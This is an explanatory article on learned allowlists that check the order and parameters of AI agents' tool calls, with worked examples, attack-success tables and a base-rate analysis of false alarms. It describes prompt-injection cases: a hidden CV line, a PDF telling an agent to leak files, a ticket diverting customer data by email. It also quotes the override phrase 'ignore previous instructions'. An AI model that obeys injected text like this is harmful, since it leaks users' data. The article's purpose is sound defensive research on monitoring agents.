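# Learned allowlists of tool-call sequences for AI agents, and the problem of rare attacks

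## Tool calls, allowlists and false alarms

A learned allowlist of tool-call sequences is a security control for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) picks actions, such as looking up a customer or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. To build the list, an operator records what the agent does during staging, a test period in which nobody attacks it. Afterward, a checking program compares each new action with the list and refuses or reports anything outside it.

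Learned allowlists are attractive because the operator needs no prior knowledge of the attack. The main objection is that when attacks are rare, a check that wrongly flags only a few percent of harmless activity will still raise far more false alarms than true ones. Most of the evidence on agents comes from unreplicated preprints from 2025 and 2026, and some of the tests are very small.

### How an agent acts

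OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the process into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a tool name with parameter values. For a question about the weather in Paris, that would be `get_weather` with the location set to Paris. The application runs the function and sends back the output, and the model then either answers the user or makes another call. This repeats until the task is done. The ordered list of calls from one task is a run (called a "trace" in many papers).

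The model writes a request for a tool call, and the application executes it. A gateway is a program that sits between the two, checks each call, and either passes it on or rejects it. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, argues that the check belongs at this point because the tools receive only what the model emits, and an attacker may have manipulated the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already sells such a gateway. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that intercepts requests outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent.

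The check can also sit inside the agent, as it does in *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026), which records the model's written reasoning along with its calls. In both designs the check covers only the calls that reach it, and Dang explicitly leaves attackers who contact the tools directly out of scope.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the model follows that text as if it came from the developer or the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks an LLM to score whether a CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may obey that line even though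 the candidate has no access to the system.

The cause is that an LLM predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text from a web form ran as a database command. Programmers could enforce the separation there, and the attack is now rare. David C doubts that LLMs can be fixed this way, and advises designers to assume that attackers can confuse the model and to put deterministic, non-LLM limits on what the system can do.

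Tools make an attack on an agent more dangerous, because in the worst case the attacker can do as much harm as if they had direct use of the tools. Abaev and colleagues describe a file named "project_summary.pdf" containing instructions for the agent to retrieve confidential documents from local storage and leak them.

### Harm that lies in the order of calls

The simplest limit on an agent's tool calls is a list of permitted tools. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting, for example, restricts the model to a subset of the tools in the request. OpenAI's guide presents the setting as a way to save money on cached prompts and doesn't mention security. Such a list can't stop an attack that uses only permitted tools. A customer-service agent has to read customer records and send emails, but an email sent straight after it reads a record may be a leak.

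Dang works through a version with three tools. In normal runs the agent calls `read_ticket`, then `write_summary`, then `send_email`. An injected instruction makes it skip the summary and email an outside address right after reading the ticket. The tool is permitted and the address is well formed, so a check on that call alone may let it through. A sequence allowlist blocks it because `send_email` never directly followed `read_ticket` in the recorded runs. The context width sets how many preceding calls the check uses. One is enough here, but catching subtler attacks takes more.

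Dang's simulated attacks give some idea of how much the order of tool calls matters. In a customer-service scenario with 15 tools, Dang ran 1,000 multi-step attempts to steal data. Of these, 42% ended in a tool that the agent had never used in staging, so a plain list of allowed tools would have stopped them. The other 58% used familiar tools in an unfamiliar order. In a scenario with 45 tools for operating a computer, only 15% ended in an unused tool, and 85% used familiar tools in an unfamiliar order. The difference makes sense, because a list of tools rules out less when the agent can legitimately do more. Dang also wrote 200 attacks that open with three harmless calls before the harmful one. Aegis, a scanner that judges calls one at a time, let 75% of them execute. Dang designed these attacks to exploit that blind spot, so they show that it exists but are little evidence of how often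 real attackers use it.

Checking the order of tool calls can also miss dangerous actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a money transfer that is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion that is dangerous because nobody approved it. An allowlist containing only sequences of tool names would pass the transfer if transfers normally happen at that stage. Learned allowlists therefore usually include permitted parameter values, and some systems also track each value's origin. The paper's central finding is that the value of such checks depends as much on what the run record contains as on how expressive the rules are. For example, a rule about approvals can't work if the log omits them.

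### Blocklists, written allowlists and learned allowlists

Computer security had these lists long before agents. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) is the standard US government guidance on them, and uses the older words "blacklist" and "whitelist". A blocklist stops known bad things and lets everything else through, as conventional antivirus software does, while an allowlist lets only known good things through.

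Blocklists do badly against prompt injection. A filter can look for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but David C points out that an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways.

A person can write an allowlist by hand. AWS gives a rule that lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds only below $500, and its gateway denies any request that no rule permits. A rule like this is easy to read and audit, but whoever writes it has to foresee the legitimate cases. Abaev and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends trips, where the rule writer would have to list every possible destination and landmark.

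A learned allowlist replaces that labour with recordings. Sedgewick and colleagues describe the software equivalent, which is to scan a freshly installed machine and use its files as the baseline. They warn against scanning a machine that people have already used, because any malware on it would go onto the list. They also note that a patched program can look like an unknown one, and the control then blocks it until somebody updates the list. Both problems apply to agents. An attack during staging can become permitted behaviour, and drift (a change in the agent, its tools or its tasks after staging) produces legitimate work that isn't on the list.

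The false-alarm problem comes from a further difference between written and learned allowlists. When a call breaks a written rule, somebody has decided that such calls are unacceptable, but when a call falls outside a learned list, we know only that it did not occur in staging. Sedgewick and colleagues use the term "graylist" for items that nobody has yet established as good or bad. Strictly speaking, an unrecorded sequence belongs on a graylist, but a learned allowlist in blocking mode treats it as bad.

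### Blocking and alerting

An alarm occurs when a call or run falls outside the allowlist, or when some other detector flags it. How to respond is a separate choice. For software in general, Sedgewick and colleagues distinguish audit mode, which logs an unlisted program but lets it run, from enforcement mode, which stops it. Some products ask the user or an administrator each time. Agent gateways have similar modes. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* offers `LOG_ONLY` and `ENFORCE`, and AWS advises customers to test their rules in `LOG_ONLY` before turning on `ENFORCE`. Abaev and colleagues raise an alert and interrupt the agent's work, but terminate the agent only in critical cases such as the deletion of personal files.

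The choice between logging and blocking flagged calls changes the effect of a mistake. A false alarm in a log takes up a reviewer's time, while one that blocks a call may ruin a customer's task. But a log entry about a real attack arrives after the email has gone out. Published attack figures also depend on this choice. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) counts an attack as stopped if the check flags its first malicious call, on the stated assumption that the gateway withholds that call and the agent does not find another route.

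### Four rates

The *detection rate* is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign calls or runs that raise one. The *base rate* is the share of all calls or runs that are attacks, and *precision* is the share of alarms that are real attacks.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, 10 of which are attacks, and the check flags 90% of the attack runs and 10% of the others.

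| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign runs | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All runs | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Precision is 9 in 108, or about 8%, so eleven of every twelve alarms are false.

The two error rates in this example are the ones that Abaev and colleagues measured. Their check caught 18 of 20 inputs that broke the policy and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 benign ones. On their test set that gives 26 alarms, 18 of them real, for a precision of 69%. With the same error rates, precision drops to 8% in the table because only one run in a hundred is a violation, compared with one input in five in their test. Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detection and false-positive rates, and in a laboratory test the researchers choose how common attacks are.

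These measured rates are rough. With 18 catches out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%, and some of the violating inputs were just malformed email addresses. Abaev and colleagues also excluded six flagged benign inputs from the false rejections because the model had made up file names or proposed irrelevant tools. Stopping those errors may well be useful, but no attacker was involved, so a security team looking for attacks would have had six more alarms to dismiss.

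Precision also depends on the mix of benign tasks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that precision varied threefold with the share of "hard negatives", benign cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false-positive rate measured on easy test tasks may therefore underestimate the rate in a deployment with many hard ones.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether a study counts calls or runs. If 1% of benign calls raise an alarm, independently of one another, a benign run of ten calls has nearly a 10% chance of raising at least one. A run can also succeed despite an alarm. On 100 benign runs that Dang had held back from staging, the gateway blocked 12 calls, but only 2 runs failed as a result. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* reports benign calls and benign tasks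 separately, which is the safer practice.

### Three views and four questions

One approach is to rely on the learned list. Dang argues that an agent with a narrow job repeats a small set of sequences, so an attacker must imitate normal work at every step to get past the list. A second view is that anomaly alarms can't be trusted where attacks are rare, even if the detector does well in a balanced test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found that detectors that ranked attacks above benign runs very well would still produce mostly false alarms at a low attack rate. A third approach uses the list only together with other rules and checks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for instance, compares calls with known legitimate executions, but also tracks whether each parameter value came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one, and sends new or untrusted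 values for further checking. These positions overlap, since Dang also recommends a second scanner behind the list for open-ended agents. They differ on four questions: whether agents repeat themselves enough for a list to cover their normal work, whether staging runs resemble deployment, how many alarms turn out to be real in tests on agents, and how much harm a false alarm does.

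## The case for learning the list from staging runs

Supporters of learned allowlists argue that an agent with a narrow job repeats a few workflows, so a modest number of staging runs captures most of its legitimate behaviour. Recording those workflows also takes less work than writing rules for them. An attacker who wants something outside the agent's job then has to make the agent call tools in a sequence that isn't on the list.

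### The method in Unix programs

The argument is older than LLMs. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues applied it to system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open or read a file. A program does its damage through system calls, much as an agent does through tool calls. The researchers monitored only programs that run with full administrative rights, which can do the most harm and have a limited range of behaviour.

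A list of complete runs would have been useless, because almost any run of a complicated program produces a full sequence that nobody has recorded before. The order of calls over short stretches turned out to be very consistent, though. So Forrest and colleagues slid a window along each recorded run and noted, for every call, which calls came one, two and three places after it. Their worked example starts from this normal run:

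`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

The resulting list permits `read` or `getrlimit` directly after `open`, and `mmap` two places after it. Now suppose a later run has `open` in fourth place instead of `mmap`. Four pairs in that run are missing from the list:

- `open` three places after `open`
- `open` two places after `read`
- `open` directly after `open`
- `getrlimit` two places after `open`

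With a window that looks three places ahead, a run of eight calls contains 18 pairs, so four mismatches give a mismatch rate of 22%. A single changed call produces several mismatches because it also falls inside its neighbours' windows.

The main test program was sendmail, a mail server. Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of, including long messages, forwarded mail and bounced mail. Sendmail made over 1.5 million system calls to handle them, which reduced to about 1,500 list entries. They estimated that the list covered about one in two million of the possible patterns, but they admit that this figure makes the method look better than it is, since sendmail could never produce most of those patterns. Comparing other programs with sendmail's list was a better test. With a window of six calls, between 5% and 32% of the pairs in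 those programs' runs were missing from the list. The method also detected several common intrusions against sendmail and lpr, a printing program.

In a later review, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) say they think this worked because server programs repeat a limited set of tasks, and many attacks force a program into code it rarely uses. Critics had complained that earlier anomaly detectors, which profiled human users, raised false alarms because users are erratic. A good detector needs to watch behavior that stays stable in legitimate use but changes under attack. The case for learning the list from staging runs therefore depends largely on whether an LLM agent behaves more like a mail server or more like a person.

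The review also found that a list learned at one site doesn't work well at another. Only 29% of the sequences that lpr produced at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also appeared in the list from the University of New Mexico. Both sites ran the same program, but people used it differently. Forrest and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because an attacker who has read the source code still doesn't know what is normal at a given site. It also means that each site has to do its own staging runs.

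Forrest and colleagues ignored the parameter values of system calls, but an agent's list can hardly do that, since an email to a customer and an email to a thief are the same tool call with different values. Agents also make far fewer calls. A Unix program can make several million system calls in a short time, while in the benchmark from *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a benign run averaged 4.7 tool calls for one agent and 9.0 for the other. A monitor for Unix programs can wait for mismatches to accumulate, and the attacks in the Unix work usually did produce dense clumps of them. A gateway in front of an agent has to decide after a single unfamiliar call, because that call may be the one that sends the data out.

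### Recordings in place of written rules

Other researchers had written formal specifications of the system calls a program was allowed to make. Forrest and colleagues preferred to collect examples, because then nobody had to work out the permitted behaviour from the program's code.

Liu and colleagues likewise say that written rules for agents take a lot of manual effort and still leave gaps that attacks get through. Abaev and colleagues add that one tool may need different rules in different agents. A research assistant uses a file-reading tool on office documents, while an IT support agent uses the same tool on system configuration files. A single rule covering both would let each agent read the other's files. A company would therefore need a rule set for each agent-tool pair, or 150 rule sets for ten agents with fifteen tools each.

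This is a good argument for automating the work, but recording doesn't remove all the labour. Someone has to lead the agent through its normal tasks during staging. For sendmail, the procedure began by enumerating the potential sources of variation, which is close to what a rule writer does. Abaev and colleagues suggest that IT staff review rare inputs before these go into the list. Dang's system needs a list of sensitive parameters, such as file paths, which somebody has to write and update by hand.

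### AgentGuardian

AgentGuardian, which Abaev and colleagues built at Ben-Gurion University, learns both a graph of tool-call orders and limits on each tool's inputs. It goes from logs to enforcement in five steps.

**Recording.** During staging, users give the agent valid tasks while a monitoring program logs the model's prompts, reasoning and replies.

The software reduces each run to its sequence of tools and builds a graph with an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one run. The stored policy also lists the calls that must come before each tool. One agent in the test, the Senior Data Researcher, lists the files in a folder, reads one or more of them, and then searches the web one or more times. A web search directly after the listing would break its policy.

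The software converts each recorded call into a vector of 150 numbers. Of these, 144 encode text: the model's reasoning, the tool type, the tool's input and the result. The other six are measurements such as the time of day, the length of the text and the processing time. A clustering algorithm then groups similar calls. For an AI travel agent, "New York", "Washington" and "Chicago" might start as three clusters and then merge into one for US cities.

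**Writing the rules.** Each cluster gets a text pattern and a set of numeric limits. The text pattern is a regular expression, a compact formula for a family of strings, such as all file names ending in ".txt". The software drafts patterns from shared beginnings and endings, and an LLM (Claude Sonnet 4.5) condenses the drafts into a short set. The numeric limits come from the smallest and largest values in the cluster. If *R*<sub>k</sub> stands for "the input matches the text pattern of cluster *k* and stays within its numeric limits", then the rule for a tool with *K* clusters is:

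call permitted = (the path to the tool is in the graph) AND (*R*<sub>1</sub> OR *R*<sub>2</sub> OR … OR *R*<sub>K</sub>)

A hook in LiteLLM, a library that connects agents to models, checks each call against this rule. In the test, a measurement counted as a violation only if it was more than twice its limit, while any call outside the permitted hours of the day counted as one.

One policy that Abaev and colleagues print shows how such rules can go wrong. It covers the Senior Data Researcher's file-reading tool and permits reading only between 07:33 and 20:25. Its text pattern is:

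`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

They describe this pattern as limiting the agent to text files in the Cars and AI folders. But the vertical bars separate alternatives, and the last one, `[^\s]*`, matches any text without spaces. As printed, the pattern would accept `./HR/salaries.txt`. An advantage of readable rules is that a person reviewing the policy could spot this and delete the last alternative. Without that review, the operator would have a much looser rule than intended.

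The number of staging runs also affected the patterns. Ten samples produced a pattern for the file-writing tool that accepted any text, while sixty produced a much narrower one, apparently because the smaller set had too little shared structure to build a useful pattern from. This is the reverse of the usual effect, in which more recordings make an allowlist more permissive by adding more behaviour to it.

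### What AgentGuardian's test measured

Abaev and colleagues tested two multi-agent applications running on GPT-4.1. The Knowledge Assistant researches a topic, writes a summary and emails it. The IT Support application diagnoses computer faults and runs commands. Each application had 60 benign runs for staging, 40 more for testing, and 10 inputs that broke the policy.

| Application | Violations caught | Benign runs refused |
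|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Assistant | 10 of 10 | 5 of 40 |
| IT Support | 8 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Both | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

The paper's examples of violations for the Knowledge Assistant include the addresses "gracewilson@@mail" and "isabellahughes.mailc", a request for a summary covering the year 2028, and a folder path pointing to the computer's installed programs. An ordinary format check on the email field would have caught both bad addresses without staging runs or a graph. The IT Support examples look more like attacks. Each is a plausible complaint with a command added, such as listing all the users on the company network or creating a scheduled task.

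Both misses were in IT Support, possibly because the complaint field is free text. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that regular expressions can't reliably separate benign from hostile instructions in such text. They don't report how many violations the graph and the input limits each caught, so the test supports the combined system but provides little evidence about whether attacks leave the recorded paths.

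The eight refusals of benign runs are more informative about the sequences. Half came from inputs up to five times longer than expected or processing that took up to ten times longer. The other half departed from the recorded workflows. So after 60 staging runs per application, about 4 of 80 benign test runs still took a route that wasn't in the graph. Abaev and colleagues conclude that staging needs a broader sample. With only 80 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 10% refusal rate is wide, from about 4% to 19%.

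### How Praetor builds its list

Praetor, the gateway Dang designed, compiles staging runs into a deterministic finite automaton. This is a set of states joined by arrows, with at most one arrow per tool leading out of any state. Each state consists of a tool and up to three calls that came before it, so `send_email` is a different state when those calls differ. Dang chose a context width of three after trying widths from one to five.

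The profiling software goes through each staging run call by call, creates any state it has not met before, and draws an arrow from the previous state to the new one. It stores the parameter values of the call on that arrow. These values then become a guard, a test that a later call must pass in order to follow the arrow. The form of the guard depends on the type of parameter:

- For a number, the guard accepts the recorded range, widened by 5% at each end. The permitted interval is [min − 0.05 × |min|, max + 0.05 × |max|].
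- For a parameter with fixed options, it accepts only the recorded values.
- For free text, a small language model turns each recorded string into a vector of 384 numbers. The guard stores the average of these vectors and a radius *r*, which is the distance from the average to the farthest recorded string plus 0.05. A new string passes if its vector lies within *r* of the average. For sensitive parameters such as file paths, the guard demands an exact match with a recorded value.

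The profiler then prunes states with fewer than three observations, since one or two examples are too few to set reliable limits. Dang defines the count as the number of recorded steps leaving a state. Taken literally, this would delete the last state of every run, because nothing follows it. The state before it would then have no steps leaving it and would also be deleted, and in a workflow without loops the deletions would continue back to the start. The working system evidently does something else, and the example below counts visits to a state instead.

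At run time the gateway keeps a pointer to the current state of each session. When the agent makes a call, the gateway looks for an arrow from that state with the tool's name and tests its guard. If the call passes, the gateway forwards it and moves the pointer along the arrow. If there is no arrow or the guard fails, the gateway blocks the call, returns a generic error and logs the event. The pointer does not move, so the agent can try a different call. For a customer-service agent with 15 tools and 500 recorded runs, Dang reports an automaton of 450 states and 620 arrows that took 12 seconds to build. Checking a call took a median of 2.2 milliseconds.

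### A support agent worked by hand

Dang's support agent, with its three tools `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`, is small enough to build on paper. Take 20 hypothetical staging runs:

- In 14 runs the agent reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email.
- In 5 runs the complaint covers two tickets, so the agent reads twice before it writes and sends.
- In 1 run the agent writes a summary, rewrites it, and then sends the email.

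These runs contain 66 calls, which give the following arrows.

| Calls so far | Next call | Times recorded | Permitted after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | `read_ticket` | 20 | yes |
| read | `write_summary` | 15 | yes |
| read | `read_ticket` | 5 | yes |
| read, write | `send_email` | 14 | yes |
| read, write | `write_summary` | 1 | no |
| read, read | `write_summary` | 5 | yes |
| read, read, write | `send_email` | 5 | yes |
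| read, write, write | `send_email` | 1 | no |

The two states from the rewritten summary were each visited only once, so pruning removes them and the arrows leading to them.

Each remaining arrow also has guards. Suppose the first tickets that the agent read in staging had numbers from 1,000 to 1,400. If the profiler treats the ticket number as numeric, the guard on the first arrow accepts numbers from 950 to 1,470. From ticket 1,471 on, the gateway would refuse ordinary new tickets until somebody updated the list.

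If hidden text in a ticket makes the agent call `send_email` right after a single `read_ticket`, to send the customer's details to an outside address, the gateway refuses the call. At that point the table permits only `write_summary` or another `read_ticket`, so the gateway would refuse even if the address were familiar.

The next day a customer submits an ordinary complaint. The agent reads it, writes a summary, finds a mistake in the summary and calls `write_summary` again. The gateway refuses this call too. The agent did the same thing in staging, but pruning removed the sequence because it had occurred only once. The agent can still send the email with the faulty summary, so the run may well finish, but with a worse result.

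Both refusals produce the same generic error and the same kind of log entry. The automaton contains nothing that distinguishes the theft from the correction, because it records only which steps were common enough in staging.

### How many attacks Praetor stopped

Dang tested Praetor on attacks from Agent Security Bench, a public collection of scenarios for attacking agents. Three of the scenarios have structured workflows: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. In each of these three, Dang ran 1,000 attempts from each of five attack families, for a total of 15,000 against every defence. An attempt counted as a success if the intended malicious action went through.

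Dang's main comparison was with Aegis, the scanner that judges calls one at a time. According to *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), it extracts all the text from a call's parameters and searches it for 22 patterns, such as database commands in suspicious forms or the names of password files. Dang also included PromptArmor, which uses an LLM to filter the agent's input before the agent makes any calls. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

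| Family of attack | No defence | PromptArmor | Aegis | Praetor | Praetor and Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step data theft | 89.5 | 75.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Direct injection | 86.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Indirect injection | 78.1 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3 | 38.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Average | 79.0 | 32.9 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

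Praetor averages 2.2%, compared with 12.8% for Aegis, and multi-step data theft accounts for 7 of the 10.6 percentage points between them. This fits the theory, since a check on the order of calls ought to help most against that family of attack. On direct injection, where the attacker's text is in the prompt itself, the two systems did equally well.

The advantage may well be smaller elsewhere. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues chose to test it on, but it let through one in eight of the attacks that its designers had not selected. Praetor's figures also come from its designer. Dang took the benign runs from ToolBench, a set of recorded tool use, while the attacks came from another collection. If the two collections favour different tools or different orders, some of Praetor's success may come from telling the collections apart. An attack on a live agent would begin in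 the middle of that agent's own routine, and might stand out less.

For five scenarios, Dang split the blocked attacks into those that used absent tools and those that used familiar tools in the wrong order. Two of the scenarios, a travel planner and a research agent, have more open-ended tasks. The last column gives the average success rate across all five attack families.

| Scenario | Blocked for an absent tool | Blocked for wrong order | Attacks that succeeded |
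|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 42% | 58% | 1.5% |
| Database administration | 28% | 72% | 1.9% |
| Operating-system automation | 15% | 85% | 3.2% |
| Travel planner | 12% | 88% | 8.6% |
| Research agent | 8% | 92% | 12.6% |

As the share of absent tools falls, attacks succeed more often, from 1.5% of the time for customer service to 12.6% for the research agent. The average across all five scenarios was 5.6%. Checking the order of tool calls matters most for the agents that the whole system protects least. Dang therefore recommends Praetor for agents with one narrow role and a small, stable set of tools.

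The customer-service split is also reported inconsistently. Dang gives `read_db`, which reads a database, as an example of a tool absent from staging. But in an analysis of the same scenario's automaton, 3 of the 142 valid paths end in `read_db`. These can't both be true of the same list, so the 42% is less certain than it looks.

In the customer-service scenario, Dang more directly tested the claim that an attack must leave the recorded paths. Dang generated 1,000 data-theft sequences by attaching malicious endings to benign openings, then checked how many fit the automaton. Only 14 did, so the limits on call order alone ruled out 98.6% of the sequences. This is partly because the automaton permits, on average, only 1.8 of the agent's 15 tools at each step. When Dang ran the remaining 14 sequences with the actual agent, the guards on text parameters blocked them all, though with so few cases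 the true success rate could be as high as 23%.

### Adding checks on meaning

A run can make tool calls in a familiar order and still make no sense. Liu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, give the example of a clinic's triage agent that reads a patient's symptoms, picks a department and fetches its checklist. If the agent picks ear, nose and throat for a patient with foot pain, the department is wrong but the order of the tool calls is normal. Their system, TraceAegis, therefore checks the order of the calls first, then whether they make sense.

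To check the order of tool calls, TraceAegis sorts tools into levels. Tools that appear in either order across the staging runs go on the same level, so a patient with ankle pain and anxiety can get the orthopaedic checklist before or after the psychiatric one. It then splits each run into short units, one for each department visited. This avoids some false alarms that a strict sequence list would raise. To check the meaning of the calls, TraceAegis uses an LLM to summarise the staging runs into conditions, such as that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new run has to use known units and satisfy their conditions.

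Liu and colleagues tested this on the triage agent and on an agent that files purchasing requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones, half with an unfamiliar sequence and half with a familiar sequence but the wrong content. On the triage agent, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judging model, TraceAegis caught 141 of the 150 runs with unfamiliar sequences and 148 of the 150 with wrong content. Without the learned units and conditions, the same model caught 120 and 113. The learned units and conditions therefore helped more when the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong.

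TraceAegis was also tested on a vulnerability-detection agent in use at a technology company, while the company's own testers attacked the agent. It flagged 132 of the 140 runs in which the testers had disrupted the agent's execution path. In one of these runs, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. These results are encouraging for checks on content, although many of the abnormal runs in the benchmark are slight alterations of normal tasks or tool replies, which may differ from what a determined attacker would produce. Because the conditions also come from recorded behaviour, a harmful run that uses only permitted calls and values will get past TraceAegis, as it will past AgentGuardian and Praetor.

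## The case that rare attacks make most alarms false

A fifth of the inputs in AgentGuardian's test broke the policy, and nearly a fifth of the runs in the TraceAegis benchmark were abnormal. An agent in real use will probably face attacks much less often. Critics of anomaly detection argue that an allowlist with the same error rates would then produce mostly false alarms, and that the people reading them would soon stop paying attention.

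### Precision from Bayes' rule

Let *D* be the detection rate, *F* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, all counted in runs. Attacks that raise an alarm make up a share *D·b* of all runs, and benign runs that raise one make up a share *F*·(1 − *b*). Precision is therefore:

precision = D·b / (D·b + F·(1 − b))

This applies Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm.

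Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, 10 of which are attacks. Suppose also that the allowlist catches 90% of attacks and flags 2% of benign runs. It then raises 9 true alarms a day and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,990). Precision is 4.3%, so a reviewer sees about 22 false alarms for each real one.

A better detection rate would hardly help. If the list caught all ten attacks, precision would rise only to 4.8%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it, to 8.3%. For half of the alarms to be real, *D·b* has to equal *F*·(1 − *b*). Because attacks are rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so *F* has to be close to *D·b*. Here that is about 0.09%, or 9 false alarms a day instead of 200. For nine alarms in ten to be real, there could be only one false alarm a day.

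The table gives the precision for other combinations, with the detection rate fixed at 90%.

| False-positive rate | 1 run in 10 is an attack | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 2% | 83% | 31% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 47% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, applies the same calculation to one detector and finds that its precision falls from 89% when one in ten inputs is an injection to 7% when one in a thousand is.

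Such low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.09%, a researcher would need about 3,300 benign runs with no false alarms. Abaev and colleagues tested on 80 benign runs and Dang on 100. Even with no false alarms, neither test would have been large enough to show that the system's rate was low enough for this example.

### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied this reasoning to intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins on computers and networks. Axelsson first published the argument in 1999, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. A longer article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

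Both versions begin with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both healthy and sick people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People who find this surprising have usually ignored how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a few dozen users. He assumed that each day it logged 1,000,000 audit records (entries describing what users and programs did) and had two attempted intrusions, each affecting 10 records. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million, a base rate of 0.002%.

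| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 66% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | about 2% |

These figures are correct given his assumptions. (The 1999 paper misprints the first as "0.66%", which the later article corrects.) Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces precision by only eight percentage points, while raising the false-positive rate a hundredfold makes the alarms nearly worthless. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is "the limiting factor" for an intrusion detector, and that it would have to be below one in 100,000 events, where an event is a group of ten records.

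An agent deployment can produce about as many events as Axelsson's installation, which had 100,000 a day. In the TraceAegis benchmark, benign runs of one agent averaged nine tool calls, so 10,000 such runs a day would produce 90,000 calls. If ten of those calls are malicious and the allowlist catches nine, at least half of the alarms are real only if it wrongly flags nine or fewer benign calls, or about one in 10,000.

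The argument also depends on how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, and thought that low precision would teach this officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to check them all. He knew of no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings were false. An attacker can exploit this distrust. Axelsson cited old advice that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to it going off for no reason.

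This is the weakest part of his case. With the error rates from the worked example, a deployment of 100 runs a day would produce about two false alarms a day and one real alarm every eleven days. One person could easily check them all, even though precision would be just as low as in the larger deployment. Whether that person stayed attentive would depend on how each check was done and how much harm a missed attack would do.

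Axelsson also compared his requirement with published results. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. But three detectors came close to the required performance. One looked for known attacks and performed best in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The other two, from a 1999 study by Warrender and colleagues, had learned short sequences of system calls from Unix programs. Of the systems he compared, these two were the most similar to a learned allowlist. He did not count them as anomaly detectors, so his pessimism about anomaly detection rests on two other systems, both from a single 1993 study. He accepted that nobody had proved the requirement impossible to meet.

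### How errors add up over a run

If each benign call has a probability *f* of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, then a run of *k* calls raises at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

If *f* is 0.5% and each run has 20 calls, the list wrongly flags about 9.5% of benign runs. To get down to the 0.09% in the worked example, it could wrongly flag only about one call in 22,000.

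Counting by runs can also raise the detection rate when an attack needs several unfamiliar calls, because flagging any one of them catches the attack. This gain doesn't apply to an attack that needs only one email.

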